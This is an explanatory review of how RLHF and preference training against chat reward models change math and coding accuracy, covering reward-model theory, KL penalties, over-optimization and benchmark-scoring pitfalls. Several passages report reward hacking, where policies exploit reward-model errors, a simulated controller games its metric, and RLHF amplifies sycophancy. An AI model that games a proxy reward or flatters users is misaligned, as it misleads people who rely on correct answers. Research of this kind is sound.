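# How training against general chat reward models changes math and coding accuracy

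## How assistants are trained on reward models, and how math and code accuracy is scored

Developers train a chat assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

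Most of those comparisons concern everyday requests, such as drafting a story, suggesting ideas, or summarizing a page. The same assistants also solve equations and write programs, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of what a reader thinks of it. Training for approval could plausibly make a model more or less careful at such work, and researchers have measured effects in both directions.

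### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that many later accounts follow. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 base models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labeling.

The contractors first wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produced the SFT model. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, so ranking produces many pairs with little labeling effort. The team used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.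 Finally, the SFT model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human involved. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps toward higher scores. The model being trained in this stage is called the policy.

"Before RLHF" can mean quite different models in different papers, because not every laboratory starts reinforcement learning from the same kind of model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did not first train their model to imitate human demonstrations. They started from a model trained to behave as if it had been given a long prompt, a method they considered closer to prompting than to fine-tuning.

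### Fitting the reward model

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

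where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

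That formula has no term for correctness. A labeler who can tell a sound derivation from a broken one may prefer the sound one, and the reward model may learn that preference, but this isn't guaranteed. Even on ordinary prompts, the signal is noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time.

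A reward model also depends on which prompts its comparisons cover. In the InstructGPT data, open-ended generation made up 45.6% of prompts, open question answering 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. The ten listed categories include neither math nor programming, and Ouyang and colleagues describe code as a tiny minority of their fine-tuning data. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 66,000 preference pairs, all on non-reasoning questions, and used a language model instead of people to judge them. A general chat reward model is one trained mostly on preferences over everyday conversation, with no check on whether answers are correct.

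### The RLHF objective

If the policy chased the reward model's score alone, it could drift to strange text that happens to score well. The standard remedy is to charge for drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

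The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the reference model gives it, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much it counts against the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

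The objective has an exact best solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Read this way, RLHF reweights what the starting model could already produce. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and the reward model puts one of them a point ahead. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy favors that answer by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ it favors it by about 22,000 to 1. An answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero however high its score.

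### Preference optimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this solution also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers to that prompt. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of the policy and the reference model, with no separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, gives each answer an implied score, $s(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and minimizes

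$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the preference pairs, which raises the probability of winning answers and lowers that of losing ones. DPO aims at the same target as RLHF but learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring fresh answers from the changing policy. The two can therefore end in different places. The original experiments covered sentiment control, summarization and dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they leave math and code open.

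### Rewards that check the answer

Some tasks can be scored without asking what people prefer. A program can compare a math answer with the known result, or run submitted code against test cases, and assign a reward accordingly. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method and used it as the last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The scoring rules can be very simple. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, describes a reproduction of DeepSeek's work that gave 2 points for a matching answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one the program could not read, then added or subtracted 1 point for format.

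DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit their errors during large-scale training. The review also states that models no longer need a reward model to learn to solve hard math and coding problems. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages and wrote poorly, so DeepSeek brought back supervised and preference-based training in later stages. Preference training therefore often comes after a model has learned to reason, when it could weaken that ability.

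### The benchmarks

Math benchmarks score only a solution's final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder set of problems from American high-school competitions, sorted into five difficulty levels. On a sample of 20 MATH problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Answers go inside a LaTeX box, and a program compares them with the official answers, ignoring harmless differences such as that between 0.5 and 1/2.

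Work on reasoning models relies heavily on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour exam set by the Mathematical Association of America. It has 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999, so blind guessing almost never works. The two versions each year total only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) pools the 2025 and 2026 exams for that or a similar reason, but this still gives only 60 problems. Scoring programs are also very literal. For GSM8K, the paper's parser takes the first number after a "####" mark in the response, so a correct answer anywhere else is marked wrong.

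Code benchmarks score a program by running it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the HumanEval problems by hand. Each problem gives a function header and a description of what the function should do, and a sample counts as correct if it passes the unit tests. They had tried scoring samples by textual similarity to a reference solution, but wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Unit tests can also miss errors. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, nearly every model's score fell, in one case by 19.3% on the single-sample measure.

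*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collects problems from coding websites at introductory, interview and competition level. It reports both strict accuracy, which is the share of problems for which the program passes every test, and a test-case average, which gives partial credit. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, passed about 15% of the test cases but passed every test on only 3.9% of the problems.

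*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. This matters because several models did markedly worse on LeetCode problems from after their training cutoff dates.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved when |
|---|---|---|
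| GSM8K | 8,500 (1,000 for testing) | final number matches |
| MATH | 12,500 (5,000 for testing) | boxed answer matches after normalization |
| AIME | 30 a year | integer matches |
| HumanEval | 164 | program passes its tests, 7.7 on average |
| APPS | 10,000 (5,000 for testing) | program passes all tests, 21.2 on average |
| LiveCodeBench | 511 by May 2024 | program passes all hidden tests, about 17 on average |

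### One attempt or many

Language models sample their answers at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. pass@1 is the chance that a single sample solves a problem, averaged over the benchmark. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples does. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged

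$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over problems. The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 are right, pass@5 comes out at 78%. The tempting shortcut, $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

Models with the same pass@1 can have different pass@k scores. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 99.9% and the second has 50%. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with ordinary fine-tuning, its score with one guess kept rising, while its score with 100 guesses peaked in the first few epochs and then fell steeply. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also affects the two measures differently.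 For one of Chen and colleagues' code models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Some developers instead report voting accuracy, which scores the most common answer among several samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training on verifiable rewards, and voting raised the final score to 86.7%. Voting accuracy in one paper is therefore not comparable to pass@1 in another.

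### The question

The effect of reward-model training on math or code accuracy is the difference between a model's benchmark accuracy before and after it is trained against a reward that never checks correctness. Both measurements use the same problems, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rule. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant does not isolate this effect, because the assistant has also gone through supervised fine-tuning and perhaps training on verifiable rewards.

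Researchers call a loss of ability on other tasks after this training an alignment tax, and a gain an alignment bonus. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that learning from preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding, although the reward model's score is only a proxy for what users want. Researchers have reported conflicting results since 2022. That year, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported an alignment tax on several public tests of reading, commonsense and translation, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a loss in small models but a gain in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters.

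## What theory predicts when the reward does not check correctness

Theory does not settle whether training on a chat reward model helps or hurts math accuracy. For a single prompt, whether accuracy rises or falls depends on whether the reward model scores the model's correct answers higher on average than its wrong ones. A developer can estimate this before training by sampling answers, grading them and scoring them with the reward model. The single-prompt calculation leaves out factors that are harder to estimate.

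### Accuracy on one prompt

With $\pi^*$ again standing for the best policy, the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a line of algebra turns the RLHF objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence, and the best policy as the updated belief. On that view, RLHF makes a model more accurate only to the extent that the scores are evidence of correctness.

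Write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization, and let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy on the prompt is then

$$A(t) = \frac{\sum_y c(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t r(y)}}{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t r(y)}},$$

and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \text{Cov}_t(c, r) = A(1-A)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

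The covariance and both average scores are taken under the policy at strength $t$, not under the reference model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove closely related results for any behavior an answer can show or lack, though they focus on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

The factor $A(1-A)$ is largest when the model solves a problem half the time, and it is zero when the model always or never solves it. Most of the change in a benchmark score should therefore come from problems the model sometimes gets right. The formula depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that gives every answer to an algebra question the same high score does not change accuracy on that question.

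Suppose the reference model solves a problem 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1), and every wrong answer scores 0.5 higher than every correct one. At $\beta = 1$, the odds are divided by $e^{0.5}$, which lowers them to 0.91 to 1 and accuracy to 48%. On a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, the same gap would lower accuracy only to 98.4%.

| Scores on the prompt | Reference model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
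|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers score 0.5 higher | 60% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Correct answers score 0.5 higher | 60% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| Correct answers score 0; most wrong ones −0.5; one wrong answer in 20 scores 3 | 60% | 61% | 49% | 7% |

In the last row, the correct answers start with the higher average score, 0 against about −0.33, so accuracy rises at first. But optimization favors the rare wrong answers that score 3, and they become a growing share of the policy's wrong answers. Past about $\beta = 3$, the wrong answers have the higher average and accuracy falls. Shapira and colleagues warn that the average gap under the reference model determines the direction of the change in accuracy only when optimization is weak.

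*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as optimization strengthens: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. Its theorem that true quality changes direction at most once is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. The theorem does hold if the share of correct answers at each reward score changes direction at most once as the score rises. If that share rises, falls and rises again, accuracy can do the same.

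Shapira and colleagues tested the sign rule on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, drawing n answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest score. As n grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the rule, though for answers that the researchers had steered toward agreement or correction. The sign needs to be measured separately for math solutions where the user gives no hint.

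### What a limit on KL guarantees

Developers often watch the KL divergence during training and treat a small value as a sign of safety. Pinsker's inequality gives the guarantee behind that habit. For any event, including "the answer is correct",

$$|A - A_{\text{ref}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2},$$

with the divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the first row of the table, the fall from 60% to 48% costs 0.03 nats. The bound allows a change of 12.5 points at that divergence, and the actual change is 12.4, so the bound is nearly exact here. The low price is no accident of the example. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) includes the approximation that for weak optimization the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$ times the variance of the reward. The variance here is 0.06, which again gives 0.03 nats.

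At a divergence of 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 points, so it rules out no change in accuracy. A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, still allows a change of 93 points. If the reference model solves a problem 60% of the time, a policy that always gets it wrong, but keeps the reference model's mix of wrong answers, is only 0.92 nats from the reference model. Ordinary amounts of optimization go well beyond that. Best-of-n has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 20 answers gives just over 2 nats.

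A policy can have a large KL divergence without losing accuracy. The KL penalty covers the whole text of an answer, so a warmer tone or a different layout can add many nats while the solutions stay as good as before.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the divergence over the training prompts, as does most RLHF code. If one training prompt in 100 is a math problem, the average can be 0.05 nats even when the divergence on math problems is 5 nats. The average leaves out prompts outside the training set.

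### Three routes from chat rewards to math accuracy

The calculation so far covers the case where the training set contains math prompts and the reward model scores the answers to them. Chat training can also change math accuracy through spillover from other prompts and by changing the length and format of answers.

The derivation gives every prompt its own separate distribution, so it leaves out spillover between prompts. Under this assumption, training only on chat prompts would not change math accuracy. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on chat prompts also changes its answers to math prompts, in a direction the formula cannot predict.

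*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a new task. At similar performance on that task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The loss of earlier abilities tracked the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task's prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the fit as $R^2 = 0.96$. If this relationship carried over to RLHF, KL divergence on chat prompts would predict the loss of math accuracy.

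*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker link. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52 ($R^2 \approx 0.27$), and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Both studies measure losses, but a chat reward that favors careful, explicit answers might improve math and coding accuracy, which a theory of forgetting would not predict.

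Rewarding length or format can change accuracy even when the reward model does not check correctness. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are long and right 70% of the time, and half are short and right 50% of the time, so that accuracy is 60%. A reward model that gives long answers one extra point, and otherwise scores all answers the same, raises accuracy to about 65% at $\beta = 1$. The covariance between reward and correctness is positive because the long answers happen to be right more often. If the two accuracies were swapped, the same reward would lower accuracy by the same amount. As long as the policy only reweights answers it could already give, this reward cannot move accuracy past that of the long answers, which is 70% in the first case and 50% in the second.

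Reward models pick up on length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that in some other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. Preference optimization without a separate reward model has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more heavily on length, and that correcting for length in the objective did not eliminate over-optimization. Format also matters because a chat-trained model may put a correct answer in a friendly closing sentence, where a literal scoring program does not check.

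### Over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimization against an imperfect reward model continues for a long time. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's score.

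The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and takes about 7.4 times the peak divergence to lose everything it gained. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to about 6 nats and then checked it with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, about 10 nats, where it still held.

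Larger proxies gave a smaller $b$, so the decline came later and was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at nearly the same divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy moving outside the data the proxy was trained on. Their example is a proxy that has only seen cases where longer answers are better, and so keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the same explanation for a simulated traffic controller that learned to score well by stopping cars indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do. Random noise in the proxy has a milder effect. If the noise is normally distributed and unrelated to quality,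 part of the optimization goes to selecting answers that the proxy scores too high by chance, but true quality still rises with the proxy score.

These curves may not predict math accuracy. The gold score rises at first because the proxy learned from gold labels, so it agrees with the gold model on typical answers. A chat proxy has no comparable link to correctness. Accuracy might also rise and then fall, or it might fall from the first step while the gold score is still improving. Stopping training when a preference score peaks therefore may not give the highest accuracy.

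A reward model trained on more comparisons can support more divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit for a simplified model in which answer quality is normally distributed. The largest achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence the policy may use. This law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

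The budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats. In the full version of the law, the sensible budget for $M$ comparisons is about $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This fraction is a stylized measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. If only one comparison in a thousand is relevant to a math problem, 100,000 comparisons support about 4.6 nats there instead of 11.5. The experiments did not test applying $p$ to math in this way, but it is consistent with the concern that a policy can overoptimize its reward model sooner on subjects the labelers rarely saw.

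### When a KL penalty fails

The formula for the best policy assumes that $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, is finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where it is infinite. It proves that if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

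A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the original model by giving extremely high-scoring answers very rarely. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers scores 1,000 and the rest average zero. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of roughly 0.006 nats. If the tail of the score distribution is heavy enough, the policy can move to rarer and higher-scoring answers, so that the divergence goes to zero while the average score keeps rising. If scores are normally distributed, answers with such extreme scores are so rare that moving even a little probability onto them causes a large divergence.

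Accuracy suffers less than the paper's title suggests. Correctness can only be 0 or 1, so by Pinsker's inequality, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the starting model has nearly the same accuracy. The policy in the example loses at most a tenth of a point. But a higher reward no longer implies higher quality, because the reward rises a lot while the model gets no better at anything.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores that looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. A language model that gave the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would be 0.03 higher. This failure therefore looks unlikely with reward models of that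 kind, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

Conversely, they proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. The declines that Gao and colleagues saw would make sense if high-error answers also tended to be bad ones. In math, that would mean the reward model overrates particular wrong solutions, such as fluent and confident ones, as in the third row of the table.

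### Why a better reward model may not train a better policy

Public benchmarks rate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are. The reward model in the third row of the table ranks 95% of correct-wrong pairs correctly, but at $\beta = 1$ the policy still ends up less accurate than it began. A reward model that scores every correct answer above every wrong one by just 0.01 raises accuracy only from 60% to 60.2% at $\beta = 1$.

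Razin and colleagues studied this second problem in actual training, where the policy moves toward the optimum in small steps and may never reach it. They proved a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward to the power $-1/3$, where the variance is taken over answers that the starting policy is likely to give, so it grows as the variance shrinks. The covariance formula similarly implies that accuracy on a prompt cannot change faster, per unit of $t$, than half the standard deviation of the reward. A reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores therefore can't raise or lower accuracy much.

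To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against several reward models, using a strong public reward model as the ground truth. One artificial reward model kept the ground truth's ranking perfectly but squeezed the scores together. Training against it produced much slower improvement than training against learned reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the policy's answers. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model, which combines perfect ranking with the lowest variance, so it does not show that accurate reward models are worse for training. Over longer training, performance levelled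 off sooner with the learned reward models than with the ground truth, and could decline.

The best reward model also changed with the policy. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies, and the one with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score. That model was also inaccurate, and the gain did not carry over to the ground truth. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward model prefers. In math, a policy would learn quickly from a chat reward model that separates answers sharply by tone and only faintly by correctness, and the reward model's score on a general benchmark would reveal little about the effect on math accuracy.

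## What can distort a before-and-after comparison of accuracy

Chat training changes the format and length of a model's answers and how much they vary between samples, all of which affect benchmark scores. A score can therefore move by ten points or more while the model's understanding of the problems stays the same. In some cases, the measured change in accuracy has had the wrong sign.

### The dispute over GPT-4's decline

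Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the same tests on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. The first version of their paper drew a lot of attention. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, but gave the impression that the test repeated a single number, 17077, when it used 500 different numbers.

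*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers themselves. The March version called almost every number prime, the June version called almost every number composite, and neither usually carried out the divisions. Because the original test contained only primes, this switch looked like a collapse in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed and that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability.

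Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composites to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random. About two-thirds of the composites in their range are divisible by 2 or 5, and the March version of GPT-4 could spot those.

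The June version had also stopped showing its work. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This hurts anyone who relies on that prompt, although a different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. A test with one fixed prompt therefore cannot show whether the model lost ability or only skipped the steps.

For code, the team submitted answers to 50 recent easy LeetCode problems to the site's own judge.

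| Model | Passes as written | Passes after removing non-code text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June models wrapped their programs in Markdown marks, which make code display neatly in a chat window but cannot be run as Python. GPT-4's pass rate fell 42 points when its output was scored as written and rose 18 points when the marks were removed. With only 50 problems, the 18-point gain is a little under two standard errors, so chance could account for it. Evaluators can avoid the formatting problem by extracting the program from both models' output before running it. They should still report the raw pass rate separately, because the prompt asked for code only.

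None of this measures the effect of a reward model. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed between March and June.

### Correct answers that the scoring program misses

Math scoring can also reject correct answers because of their format. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard that showed each model five worked MATH problems and required its answer to end in one fixed sentence. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the user ChuckMcSneed noted that this chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored far below its own base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that the scoring program rejected correct answers in any other format, and that heavily instruction-tuned models were losing the ability to copy a format from examples. In *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, another user, invalid-access (2024), found Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct listed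 at 2.72%, and a parsing failure seemed the likely cause there too.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points when the company re-scored all 3,751 submitted models with a more flexible parser. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because the old parser could not read the LaTeX boxes in which those models usually put their answers.

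Errors in extracting answers vary a lot in size between models, so they do not cancel in a comparison. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5% on GSM8K and GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.2% when humans read the answers. With an automatic parser, they scored 80.2% and 89.8%, which put GPT-4 Turbo 9.6 points ahead. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% on the same benchmark with a strict pattern match and 75.5% when another language model extracted the answers.

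In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 instruction-tuned models, asking each to finish with a line giving its final answer. Pattern matching understated math accuracy by 5 to 30 points for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they list. It understated the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the most, by 30.4 points, as that model misformatted more than 60% of its math answers. It understated the 8-billion-parameter version by 5.4 points.

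Bad parsing usually understates the chat model's accuracy, but it can also understate the starting model's. In that case, a model that learns only the answer format appears to have learned mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than official or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly measured starting model.

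The remedy for parsing errors is to use a tolerant parser on both models, check a sample of its decisions by hand and report how many answers it could not parse. A language model can parse the answers if someone checks its output. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human readers on all 100 sampled GSM8K answers.

### Prompts and chat templates

Developers train chat models on text in a chat template, which surrounds each user message and each reply with special markers. A base model has usually seen few such markers and does better with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the question. Any single prompt therefore favors one of the two models.

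*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that omitting the chat template lowered accuracy, particularly for instruction-tuned models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding it sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models. Testing a chat model on bare few-shot examples therefore tends to understate its accuracy, and testing a base model inside a template tends to exaggerate the gain from training. These are only tendencies, since *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the template lowered accuracy on all six models it tested.

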